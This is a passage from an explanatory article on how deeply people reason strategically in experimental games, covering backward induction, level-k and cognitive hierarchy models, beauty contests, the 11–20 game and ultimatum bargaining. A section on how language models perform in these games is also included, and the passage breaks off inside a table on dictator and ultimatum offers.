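# How sophisticated people's strategic reasoning is in bargaining, deception and commitment

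## What strategic sophistication means and how experiments measure it

Strategic sophistication is a person's skill at making decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. People use it when they haggle over a house or bet on a weak hand at cards. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, usually assumes that players reason without limit and expect everyone else to do the same. Real people may fall short of that. For decades economists and psychologists have tried to measure by how much, mostly by having volunteers play small games for money and comparing their choices with those of a player who reasons without limit.

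When a volunteer departs from the theoretical solution, the reason is hard to identify. She may have reasoned badly, reasoned well about an opponent who reasons badly, or cared about something other than money. Anyone hoping to profit from her behaviour needs to know which explanation is right, because a little practice can eliminate a mistake but probably won't change a preference for fairness.

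### A two-move game, solved

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, rules about who moves when and who knows what, and payoffs. A payoff is what a player ends up with. In the laboratory this means money, but the theory works just as well if it means whatever the player values. Much of the later trouble arises because players don't always value only money.

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play a two-player game once. The first player, Anna, can stop or pass. If she stops, she gets 80 and the second player, Ben, gets 50. If she passes, Ben can help, which gives Anna 90 and himself 70, or spoil, which gives Anna 20 and himself 68.

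A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what that player believes the others will do. If Anna believes that Ben will help, her best response is to pass, which earns her 90 instead of 80. If she believes that he will spoil, her best response is to stop and keep 80 instead of getting 20.

Backward induction means solving a game of several moves by working out the last move first and reasoning back to the start. Ben moves last, and he helps because he gets 70 instead of 68. Anna can foresee this, so she passes and gets 90 instead of 80.

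The pair of strategies "Anna passes, Ben helps" is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which Ben plans to spoil and Anna stops. Anna cannot do better, because passing would leave her with 20. Ben cannot do better either, because Anna has ended the game and he gets 50 whatever he planned. But this equilibrium rests on a plan Ben would drop if he had to act on it, since spoiling gives him 2 less than helping. Theorists exclude such cases with a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which the players would carry out every threat and promise if the time came. Only "Anna passes, Ben helps" meets that standard.

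### Four abilities under one word

Ben can find his best move just by seeing that 70 is more than 68. Anna has to predict someone else's move, which is a different and much less common ability.

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used games in which the players form a ring to measure whether people are rational and whether they believe others are. Each player's payoff depends on her own choice and on that of the next player along, except that the last player has one option that is best whatever anyone else does. Two versions of the game differ only in the last player's payoffs. The player one place up the ring has a reason to switch between versions only if she believes that the last player will pick his best option. The player two places up must also believe that her neighbour believes this. From who switched, Kneeland estimated that 93 percent of subjects were rational,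 meaning that they saw their own best move. Only 71 percent also believed that others were rational, 44 percent also believed that others believed it, and 22 percent went at least one step further. The percentages fall steeply once subjects have to predict other people. They measure beliefs, however, so somebody who stops after two steps may be unable to reason further or may doubt that her neighbours can.

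A player can also change what others do by binding herself. A credible commitment is a step that visibly removes or penalises a player's own later options, so that others must take the announced course as given. Suppose Ben could give a referee a deposit before the game and forfeit it if he spoils. Anna could then pass without worry, and Ben would earn 70 instead of 50. A player can also gain by committing to do harm. *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* (Beard and Beil, 1994) tested a version in which Ben earned 6.00 if Anna stopped and at most 5.00 if she passed. In that version, Ben would gain by committing to spoil, because Anna would then stop. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on such moves. They take more than good prediction, because Ben could predict Anna's reasoning perfectly and still not think of giving up an option.

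The remaining ability is reasoning about being predicted. A rock-paper-scissors player with a habit loses to anyone who has noticed it, so a careful player considers what her past choices reveal. Philosophers study an extreme case in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a very reliable predictor. In this problem, causal decision theory (choose the act with the best expected effects) and evidential decision theory (choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand) recommend opposite choices.

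### How laboratory experiments work

Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016), in *Fluid Intelligence and Cognitive Reflection in a Strategic Environment*, followed a typical experimental procedure and used a game with the same payoff structure as Anna and Ben's. They recruited 200 people in Paris, most of them students, and gave each a computer. The experimenters read the instructions aloud and then set a short comprehension quiz. Without the quiz, a strange choice might only mean that someone had misread the rules.

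Participants earned about 18.83 euros on average for a session of 45 to 60 minutes. Ten euros came from fixed fees, and the rest depended on a single round of the game, which the experimenters drew at random at the end. This made every round equally valuable, so a person who did well early had no reason to play carelessly later. Nobody knew who their partners were, which rules out favours and grudges outside the room.

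Everyone kept the same role for ten rounds and met a new partner each time. If the pairs had stayed together, Anna might have passed in round one to earn Ben's goodwill for round two, which would have made it a different game. Rematching gave the experimenters ten one-off games and still let them watch people learn. People improved enough that an experimenter who stopped after one round would have judged them much less sophisticated. In one version of the game, the share of pairs who reached the backward-induction outcome rose from 33 percent in the first round to 70 percent in the last. In a version with different payoffs, it rose from 20 to 53 percent.

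Experience seems to matter most for longer chains of reasoning. In *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making*, participants who did well on tests of cognitive reflection and working memory relied more on strategies of up to two steps, even without feedback. But even they needed to see results before using three-step strategies.

### Why a choice does not reveal the reasoning behind it

Anna's choice is weak evidence of how deeply she reasoned. If she stops, she may have seen a safe 80 and looked no further, or she may have worked through the whole game and not trusted Ben to do the same. Passing is not much better evidence, since someone who just picks the largest number on the screen, without thinking about Ben, also passes. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2020), in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, point out that much of the experimental literature is close to circular, because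 researchers infer deep reasoning from a choice after assuming that deep reasoning produces that choice.

Doubt about the other player can also be correct. If *p* is the probability that Ben helps, passing earns Anna 90*p* + 20(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 80 only if *p* is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. When Goeree and Holt ran the game, 75 percent of the Bens who got the move helped, so passing was worth 72.5 on average, less than the 80 from stopping. The 52 percent of Annas who stopped therefore made the better choice, although they departed from the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Their choice is a small example of exploitation, which means earning more than equilibrium play would by best responding to an opponent's regular mistakes.

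Hanaki and colleagues collected results from many versions of this game. The table shows seven of them, with Anna's payoff before Ben's. The last column shows the result of the calculation above for each version. In every version, backward induction implies that Anna should pass and Ben should help.

| Version | Anna stops | Ben helps | Ben spoils | Annas who stopped | Bens who helped, if given the move | Help rate above which passing pays |
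|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goeree and Holt, spoiling costs Ben 60 | 80, 50 | 90, 70 | 20, 10 | 16% | 100% | 86% |
| Same, spoiling costs Ben 2 | 80, 50 | 90, 70 | 20, 68 | 52% | 75% | 86% |
| Same, larger sums, spoiling still costs Ben 2 | 400, 250 | 450, 350 | 100, 348 | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Beard and Beil, baseline | 9.75, 3.00 | 10, 5.00 | 3, 4.75 | 66% | 83% | 96% |
| Same, stopping pays Anna less | 7.00, 3.00 | 10, 5.00 | 3, 4.75 | 20% | 100% | 57% |
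| Baseline, but spoiling costs Ben more | 9.75, 3.00 | 10, 5.00 | 3, 3.00 | 47% | 100% | 96% |
| Same, and stopping pays Ben more | 9.75, 6.00 | 10, 5.00 | 3, 3.00 | 86% | 100% | 96% |

Beard and Beil concluded that apparently rational people are often unwilling to rely on the self-interest of others, even though nearly everybody in their experiment acted in their own interest. The table supports this, but in most versions of the experiment the safe payoff was so close to the best one that a 4 percent chance that Ben would act against his own interest was enough to justify taking the safe payoff, and Anna, who has never met Ben, can hardly rule out a chance that small.

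The bottom two rows are the hardest to explain by self-interest alone. They differ only in the amount Ben receives if Anna stops. Ben can no longer get that money when it is his turn to move, so a Ben who wants only money ignores it, and an Anna who expects this should ignore it too. Yet the share of Annas who stopped rose from 47 to 86 percent. Some may have wanted Ben to have his 6.00, and others may have feared that he would take revenge for losing it.

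Both motives involve social preferences, which means caring about fairness, reciprocity or other people's payoffs as well as one's own money. Social preferences are a rival explanation for almost every result in this field. The economists Dufwenberg and Gneezy give the example of a lost wallet. The finder can keep it or take it to the police, and the owner, on collecting it, can pay whatever reward she likes. If both care only about money, the owner pays nothing, the finder foresees this and keeps the wallet, and both are worse off than if he had returned it for a decent reward. A finder who returns the wallet may have reasoned correctly that the owner would feel obliged to reward him, so his choice shows a failure of backward induction only if we assume that she wants nothing but money.

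### Telling the explanations apart

One remedy is to replace Ben with a computer. In four of their ten sessions, Hanaki and colleagues told participants, in bold type, that a computer would make the helpful choice in every round. If Anna still stops, she cannot be doubting her partner, and she has nobody to be fair to. Only participants with higher scores on Raven's test, a set of picture puzzles that measures reasoning, behaved differently with the computer than with people, so doubt was apparently not why low scorers stopped. However, test scores explained only a small part of the failures overall.

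Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, used robot opponents to break down the gap between people's offers and the equilibrium. Their subjects bargained over money in up to three rounds. The subgame-perfect opening offer was $1.25 and an equal split was $2.50. Subjects offered other people $2.11 on average, which was 86 cents above the equilibrium. They offered an average of $1.84 to robots that they knew played the subgame-perfect strategy, and $1.22 after instruction in backward induction. Replacing the human opponent with a robot therefore removed about 27 cents of the gap, and instruction removed the rest. Johnson and colleagues argue that theories of fairness alone cannot account for the gap, because a person with nobody to be fair to should make the equilibrium offer without instruction. The 27 cents are harder to interpret than the rest,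 because playing a robot removes both the concern for fairness and the doubt about what the opponent will do.

Asking people what they expect can separate those two. The experimenter pays Anna for an accurate forecast of Ben's choice and then checks her move against it. If Anna stops when she puts the chance of help at 70 percent, she is best responding to her belief, but if she stops when she puts it at 98 percent, her move needs some other explanation. However, the question may prompt Anna to think about Ben when she otherwise would not have.

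Experimenters can also record what people look at. *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, an earlier bargaining study by Johnson and colleagues' group, introduced software for this purpose. Backward induction requires a bargainer to study the last round's sum before the first round's. Johnson and colleagues' untrained subjects did not look at the sums in that order, or for long enough, and no theory of fairness explains why people who could do the calculation would skip the numbers it requires. Decision time is a cruder measure. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier found that people took longer over choices that require more steps of reasoning. But when the experimenters raised the rewards for thinking further, people made more of those choices and made them faster, so decision times are informative only if the stakes stay fixed.

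Experiments can also test strategic reasoning by changing the stakes. In the games of Goeree and Holt, cutting the cost of spoiling from 60 to 2 did not change the equilibrium, but it raised the share of players in Anna's role who stopped from 16 to 52 percent. Multiplying Anna's payoffs by five, while Ben still had only 2 at stake, raised it to 80 percent. More money made people more cautious and took them further from equilibrium. Failures also persist when the prizes are large. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) reports them from more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*, whose contestants take turns in a game that backward induction solves.

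### The competing accounts

People may reason only a step or two. Economists express this idea in the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, in which players differ in how many steps they take. If the idea is right, people should make mistakes even against a robot whose behaviour they know, and teaching should reduce those mistakes.

People may instead be able to reason further but doubt that others do. If so, they should show their full ability, without any teaching, when they play against a robot they can rely on, and their stated beliefs should justify their choices against humans. Another possibility is that people reason well but want more than money. In that case, their generosity and spite should disappear when their opponent isn't human.

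In the last account, emotions and norms substitute for calculation. A person who gets angry at a low offer, without planning to, may get as good a deal as one who planned a threat. If so, her behaviour should depend more on whether she feels insulted and on what is customary than on the payoffs, and teaching her backward induction should change it little.

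## Guessing games and the number of steps people reason

To count the steps in people's reasoning, an experimenter needs a game in which each further step leads to a different choice. The best-known is the beauty contest. Each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins a fixed prize. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 described newspaper competitions in which readers had to pick the face closest to their average preference.

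A player who has no idea what the others will do might expect them to average 50, the middle of the range, and guess two thirds of that, or 33. If she expects everyone else to reason this way, she should guess two thirds of 33, which is 22. One more step takes her to 15, the next to 10, and so on towards 0. Everyone guessing 0 is the only Nash equilibrium, because with any other set of guesses, the player with the highest guess could improve her chances by lowering it.

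Theorists usually reach 0 with a different argument. The average can't exceed 100, so two thirds of it can't exceed 67, and no guess above 67 makes sense. If everybody sees this, no guess above 44 makes sense either, and repeating the step brings the limit down to 0. The argument requires each player to believe that the others are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on without end. Kneeland's ring games suggest that few people would follow it far, since fewer than half of her subjects reasoned beyond the belief that others are rational.

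### What people guess

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play four rounds in a classroom, seated far apart. In four of her ten groups, 67 people in all, the target was two thirds of the average guess. After each round she put all the guesses, the average and the winning number on the blackboard. The winner of each round got 20 German marks, about $13. Concern for fairness can hardly matter here, because somebody gets the 20 marks whatever people guess.

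The average guess in the first round was 36.73. Nobody guessed 0, and 10 percent guessed above 67. Nearly half of the other guesses were close to 33 or 22, with few in between. At most 10 percent of people went three steps or further. People weren't picking numbers at random, because their guesses changed with the target. In three groups Nagel set the target at half the average, and the mean guess fell to 27.05. In the remaining three she set it at four thirds of the average, and the mean rose to 60.12. She also found that a starting point of 50 fitted the guesses better than 100, where the theorists' argument starts.

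The average guess then fell from round to round in all four of the two-thirds groups.

| Two-thirds group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.7 | 28.6 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| B | 37.7 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| C | 32.9 | 20.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| D | 36.4 | 26.5 | 16.7 | 8.7 |

Nagel found no sign that people learned to reason further over the rounds. When she measured each later guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common guess stayed about two steps below that average in every round. About 73 percent of the changes from round to round fitted a simpler rule, which requires no thought about what anyone else is thinking. People who had guessed too high, relative to the last average, usually made a bigger cut from the average the next time, and people who had guessed too low usually made a smaller one.

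In the groups with the four-thirds target, everyone choosing 100 is an equilibrium, and from the second round on, 100 was also the best response to the others' actual choices. The share of people who chose it rose from 16 percent in the second round to 59 percent in the third and 68 percent in the fourth. Some of those who chose other numbers wrote that they wanted to pull the average down again, or that a share of a split prize was too small to bother giving the obvious answer. In the two-thirds groups, 0 was never the best response, and only one player chose a number below 1 in the last round.

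### The level-k model

Nagel and, at about the same time, the economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson turned this pattern into the level-k model. Level-0 players do not reason strategically. They pick any option with equal probability, or they pick an obvious one. Level-1 players best respond to level 0, level-2 players best respond to level 1, and so on. In a beauty contest with the target at *p* times the average, a level-*k* player guesses

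50 × *p*^*k*

which for *p* = 2/3 gives the chain 50, 33, 22, 15. Economists have since applied the model to auctions, price competition and lying.

A player's level, like Anna's choice in the two-move game, reflects what she thinks of the other players as well as her own reasoning. We also can't tell from a guess of 22 whether she went through the steps at all.

Chen, Huang and Wang (2017), in *A Window of Cognition*, tried to observe people's reasoning steps as they happened. In their version of the game, two players each choose a square on a grid and earn more the closer they get to a target such as "four squares to the left of the other player". People can count squares with their eyes, so an eye-tracker can record the counting. They tracked 17 students at the California Institute of Technology through 24 such games and assigned each a level from eye movements alone. The average was 2.00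 steps, and for ten of the 17 the level matched the one implied by their final choices. This small sample from a very selective university doesn't show how the public reasons, but at least some people do seem to go through the steps one by one. An opponent who knew where a player had looked could have used this to earn about 60 percent more.

### The 11–20 game

The beauty contest has two drawbacks as a measure of how many steps people reason. A player's best guess changes with every small change in what she expects of others, and a player who has met the puzzle before can answer 0 without reasoning. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game without these problems. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive the amount they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

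The obvious request is 20. A player who expects it should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Undercutting costs the other player nothing, so fairness again gives no reason to avoid it. No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because at least one player would always gain by changing his. In equilibrium, players randomize over the requests from 15 to 20, each of which earns 20 shekels on average.

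Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The last column of the table shows what each request would have earned on average against these students.

| Request | Share in equilibrium | Share of students | Average earnings against the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
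| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

Requests of 17, 18 and 19, which correspond to three steps, two steps and one step of reasoning, made up 74 percent of the total, compared with 45 percent in equilibrium. After choosing, the students unexpectedly had to explain their requests on the back of the form. Nearly all of those who requested 17 to 19 described level-k reasoning. Only one student described a fourth step, and those who requested less than 17 often said they had guessed.

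In case 20 was not a salient enough starting point, Arad and Rubinstein ran a version in which a player who asked for 20 also won the bonus if the other asked for 11. This did not deepen anyone's reasoning. Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, found that repetition doesn't help much either. Under time pressure, choices moved closer to equilibrium, but this can hardly be because people in a hurry think more deeply, and Lindner and Sutter suspect a coincidence.

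Close variants of the game have since produced results that the level-k model cannot explain. Models in which players sometimes err, and expect others to err, fit these results better.

### A mixture of levels

In the level-k model, a level-3 player believes that everyone else is at level 2. That is an odd thing to believe about a room full of strangers. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) proposed the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player best responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. They assumed that the number of steps people take follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. If the average number of steps is τ, the share of players who take *k* steps is

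*f*(*k*) = *e*^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!

A player who takes *k* steps cannot imagine anyone who takes as many as she does. She does, however, have the proportions of the lower levels right. Her belief that a given opponent takes *j* steps, for any *j* below *k*, is

*f*(*j*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)]

People typically average about 1.5 steps of reasoning across many games, according to Lee and Kader (2024) in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. With τ = 1.5, the formula puts 22 percent of players at step 0 and 33 percent at step 1. A step-2 player thinks everyone else is at one of these two steps, so she believes that 22/55, or 40 percent, are at step 0 and 60 percent are at step 1. In the beauty contest she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and she guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. Her belief about the others is wrong, because 44 percent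 of players take two or more steps.

| Steps | Share of players | Guess, cognitive hierarchy | Guess, level-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 22.8 | 9.9 |
| 5 or more | 2% | about 22.4 | 6.6 or less |

In the level-k column, the more a player thinks, the closer she gets to 0. In the cognitive hierarchy column her guess settles at about 22.3. The guesses of the whole population average 33.5, and two thirds of 33.5 is 22.3, so the deepest thinkers end up at the winning number. (Nagel's subjects averaged a little more than 33.5, which suggests that they took slightly fewer than 1.5 steps.)

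The same thing happens in the 11–20 game, where Arad and Rubinstein estimated an average of 2.36 steps. In their cognitive hierarchy estimate, everybody who takes three or more steps asks for 17, so we can't tell whether a student who asked for 17 could reason no further or could have but saw no gain in it.

Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated that the average number of steps was higher for more educated groups, in simpler games, and when experimenters asked players what they expected others to do. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, mention that level-k models also fit choices outside the laboratory, such as those of Swedes in a lottery that pays whoever picks the lowest number nobody else has picked. The models also explain why films that studios hide from critics until opening day earn more than they otherwise would. Apparently many filmgoers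 don't think about the studio's motives enough to take the missing reviews as bad news.

### Whether a person's level is a stable trait

If a level measures a skill, someone who reasons two steps in one game should reason roughly two steps in the next. Georganas and colleagues tested this with ten games of two kinds. Four were undercutting games, presented as payoff tables, in which players at each higher level pick a lower number. The other six were two-person guessing games. Each player had her own range of allowed guesses and multiplier, such as 0.7 or 1.5, and earned more the closer her guess came to that multiple of the other player's guess.

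People's levels were moderately stable across the undercutting games, and a person who reasoned further than another in one game usually did so in the next. But a person's level in one guessing game did not predict her level in another, although the guessing games differed only in their numbers. Short quizzes of intelligence and strategic skill mostly did not predict levels in either kind of game.

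Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several rules of thumb and that the look of a game triggers one or another of them. An earlier experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford gives this some support. It used the same kind of guessing game, and many more people chose exactly as the level-k model predicts. Those subjects had read much longer instructions and had passed a test in which they calculated best responses. Part of the step-by-step reasoning in these experiments may therefore come from the training that subjects received.

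People's levels look no more consistent when researchers compare games that differ more. Cerigioni and colleagues (2019) had people play both ring games and beauty contests, and found a correlation of only 0.10 between their levels in the two. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), who cite this figure in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, suspected that people's ability was stable but their beliefs about their opponents kept changing.

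### Limited ability or doubt about others

To test this, Chen, Fong and Lin fixed people's opinion of their opponents by having them play ring games and two-person guessing games against computers that they were told were fully rational. In a comparison condition, the same people played against choices that earlier human players had made. Their decisions did not affect anyone else's payoff in either condition, so fairness could not explain a difference between the conditions, whereas it could have in Johnson and colleagues' experiment with robots.

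People reasoned further against the computers, so doubt about how far human opponents would reason had been holding some of them back. Their levels also became more stable. About 38 percent had the same level in both kinds of game, compared with about 32 percent expected by chance. When two subjects differed, the one who reasoned further in the ring games was more than three times as likely to stay ahead in the guessing games as to fall behind. These results support a stable trait, though not a very strong one.

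Many people still failed to reach the equilibrium against a computer that they had every reason to trust, so ability matters too. In one part of their experiment, Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one guess was best whatever the other player did. Very few people chose it, even though doubt about the other player was no reason to avoid it. Chen, Fong and Lin report that Jin (2021) used ring games in which players moved in turn and found that about half of those who stopped after two or three steps of reasoning had reached the limit of their ability.

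The limit on how many steps people reason may depend on the stakes. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) treat thinking as effortful. In their model, a player behaves as if she takes another step only when its value, which depends on the payoffs, outweighs the effort, which depends on her ability. She then plays according to her own limit or the number of steps her beliefs about her opponent call for, whichever is lower.

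They tested the model on a modified 11–20 game in which players who tie get 10 extra. This stops the chain of reasoning at 11, where it would otherwise jump back to 20. They divided their subjects into two groups, by field of study in one version and by test score in the other, and told them which group their opponent came from. People played as if they had taken more steps when the bonus was larger and when their opponents seemed more sophisticated. The opponent's group mattered most when the bonus was small.

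The effect of the opponent is good evidence for doubt, because the same person with the same ability chose differently. The effect of the bonus is harder to interpret, because a large bonus makes a low request a better gamble even for someone who has not thought any further. In Arad and Rubinstein's original game, tripling the bonus to 60 would have moved the best response to their students' choices from 17 to 16.

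The models discussed so far also assume, though they need not, that a player always thinks herself at least a step ahead of everyone else. Someone who can reason two steps can model opponents who take one step or none, but not an opponent who takes three, even if she may well suspect that she is facing one. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, looked for people in this position by comparing two games. In one, the opponent has an option that is best for him whatever happens, so a player can predict his choice if she simply believes he is rational. In the other, she can predict his choice only by working out how he reasons. The payoffs are set so that a player who trusts her prediction should value the second game more.

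Participants chose their moves and then stated what each game was worth to them. About half of the choices contradicted the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. The share was 64 percent among participants who believed that their opponent was rational. These participants apparently expected their opponent to play sensibly but could not predict which moves that would involve.

It is less clear that they thought the opponent was smarter than they were. Halevy and colleagues had every participant play against both a doctoral student in economics and an undergraduate. If fear of a smarter opponent were the explanation, people should have lost confidence mainly against the doctoral student. About 12 percent of participants followed this pattern, but 16 percent showed the reverse, and 72 percent reasoned the same way against both.

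Researchers can also ask people what they believe others will do, and analyze the answers together with people's own choices. Gill and Rosokha (2026) did this in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The 394 students played 25 repeated games, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each round. Before each repeated game, they picked a complete plan from a list of ten. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely they thought others were to pick each plan.

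A student who plans to defect in every round may believe that others choose their plans at random, which would put her at level 1, or expect everyone else to defect too, which would put her at level 2. She makes the same choice either way, so researchers can tell her level only from the belief she states. Gill and Rosokha could classify a substantial fraction of the students as level 1 or level 2. Students who did better on picture puzzles like Raven's were more likely to be at level 2, and more students were at level 2 in the last game than in the first.

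The classification depends on how much error a researcher allows. Gill and Rosokha chose the tolerance that let them assign a single level to as many people as possible. This favors the model, though they report that other tolerances lead to the same conclusions. Their finding on experience is also in some tension with Nagel's, whose subjects did not reason further over time. But she gave them only four rounds, and people have more to learn about choosing a plan for a whole repeated game than about choosing a single number.

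### Why the equilibrium guess loses

A machine that plays the equilibrium of the beauty contest guesses 0, which is right only if everybody else guesses 0 too. It would almost certainly have lost in the first round of Nagel's two-thirds groups, where the average guess was 36.7. Two thirds of that is 24.5, and any guess between 0 and 49 is closer to 24.5 than 0 is. Adding the machine's 0 to a group of 16 people would have lowered the winning number only to about 23.

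To do well, the machine needs a good estimate of the group's average. It doesn't need any individual's level or the reason people stop where they do. After the first round, it can base its estimate on the last average. In Nagel's two-thirds groups the average typically fell by about a third from one round to the next, so the next average should be about two thirds of the last one, and the machine should guess two thirds of that, or 4/9 of the last average. In the second round of these groups, this rule would have come within 1.5 of the winning number in three groups and within 3.3 in the fourth. It wouldn't guarantee a win, because many of the human guesses were just as close.

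In the 11–20 game, a machine that followed the equilibrium mixture against Arad and Rubinstein's students would have earned about 20.3 shekels on average, the same as the average student. Many students asked for 18, and a machine that always asked for 17 would have exploited this and earned 23.0, about 13 percent more. That advantage would last only until the students noticed.

### Language models in guessing games

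A language model trained on text about the beauty contest can state the equilibrium, 0, and perhaps roughly what people guess, but it may not combine the two when it chooses a number. Lee and Kader tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on the beauty contest, the 11–20 game and two-person guessing games, taking 100 independent answers from each model. In the beauty contest and the 11–20 game, all six could pick the best response when told what the other players would do. Without that information, most of them reasoned fewer steps than people do. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had special training in step-by-step reasoning, reasoned more steps than people in most of the games. Lee and Kader describe this as outperforming humans, but they measured the number of steps, and a guess based on more steps can easily lose.

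Later results suggest that strong models now overestimate how many steps people reason. Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that when Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) ran beauty contests, leading models guessed about 18 and people guessed about 37. In the two-thirds game, 18 is the best response to an average of 27. If the average is really 37, the winning number is nearly 25, so a model that guesses 18 assumes people reason further than they do.

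Teo's own experiments, on the older Qwen 2.5 family of models, point to a different weakness. Larger models reasoned at higher levels, but none seemed to revise its view of the other players as a game went on. In a ten-round game where players contribute to a common pot, people gradually give less as they see others holding back, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The paper is a working draft that tests a single family of models, so it is weak evidence about newer ones.

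Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four more recent models: DeepSeek v4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. To prevent the models from simply recalling published answers, the researchers changed the numbers in known games and built a new game. In it, five players form a ring and successive levels of reasoning lead to choices of 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model cannot succeed by subtracting the same amount each time. When given a description of how many steps their opponent took, the models stayed accurate up to a depth of ten, far deeper than people reason in these games.

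In another condition, the models got no description of the opponent, only 30 of its past moves, and had to infer its level from them. Accuracy fell sharply, and by more in some games than in others. Across the experiments, the models erred by taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, not by miscalculating the best response. They did much better when their written reasoning explicitly addressed what the opponent was thinking. The opponents were simulated, each with one fixed level and some random error. Real people would probably be harder to predict, because their levels can change from one guessing game to the next.

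## Ultimatum and alternating-offer bargaining

Fairness matters little in guessing games, but it can matter in bargaining because the players are dividing money. A generous offer may therefore come from calculation or from a wish to be fair. Economists have tried for more than forty years to separate these motives with a very short game called the ultimatum game.

In the ultimatum game, which the economist Werner Güth and his colleagues introduced in 1982, a proposer offers a responder part of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest, but if she rejects it, both get nothing.

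Suppose the sum is $10 and both players want only money. The responder should accept any positive amount, because the alternative is nothing. The proposer can foresee this, so he offers a cent and keeps $9.99. That is the subgame-perfect prediction, but the game has many other Nash equilibria. If the responder plans to reject anything below $4, for example, the proposer's best response is to offer exactly $4, so she never has to reject an offer. Backward induction excludes this equilibrium because a responder who wants only money would still take $3 if offered it.

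Proposers offer around 40 percent on average, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent, according to a summary of earlier experiments in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026). In many experiments, an even split is the most common offer.

The rejections can't be failures of backward induction, because a responder who turns down $2 has no later move to work out and can see that $2 is more than nothing. She may dislike unequal splits or be angry at the proposer. She may also be following a habit from everyday life, where refusing a bad deal can bring a better one next time. The proposer has the harder problem because he has to predict what she will do.

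### When a generous offer pays

A proposer who cares only about money should weigh what he keeps against the chance that the responder accepts. The acceptance rates in this table are invented but follow the usual pattern. The middle column shows how often responders must accept an offer for the proposer to earn more on average than he would from an even split that everybody accepts.

| Offer out of $10 | Proposer keeps | Acceptance rate needed to beat an even split | Assumed acceptance rate | Proposer's average earnings |
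|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9 | 56% | 30% | $2.70 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | 50% | $4.00 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | 75% | $5.25 |
| $4 | $6 | 83% | 95% | $5.70 |
| $5 | $5 | – | 100% | $5.00 |

Here, an entirely selfish proposer offers $4. A machine that played the subgame-perfect equilibrium would offer a cent and usually earn nothing. It could do better using only the acceptance rates, without information on why people reject offers. It could do better still with each responder's minimum acceptable offer, the smallest share she says she will accept. Experimenters sometimes ask for this figure before the responder sees the offer.

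The reasons for rejection matter once conditions change, so economists have tried to model them. A common model is inequality aversion. Suppose the responder values her own money but subtracts α dollars for every dollar by which the proposer gets more than she does. If he offers her a share *s* of a sum *S*, accepting is worth

*S* × [*s* − α(1 − 2*s*)]

and rejecting is worth 0, because it leaves both with nothing. She therefore accepts if *s* is at least α/(1 + 2α). With α at one third, she rejects anything below 20 percent. A selfish proposer who knows this offers her exactly 20 percent, and both of them have then played a subgame-perfect equilibrium, though in a game whose payoffs include her dislike of inequality.

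Experimenters test whether proposers are generous or cautious by removing the responder's power to reject. In this version, called the dictator game, the proposer decides how much to give. Carpenter et al. (2005) had students play either the ultimatum game or the dictator game for $10 or $100, with about 20 proposers in each condition.

| | Ultimatum, $10 | Ultimatum, $100 | Dictator, $10 | Dictator, $100 |
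|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share given | 45% | 41% | 33% | 25% |
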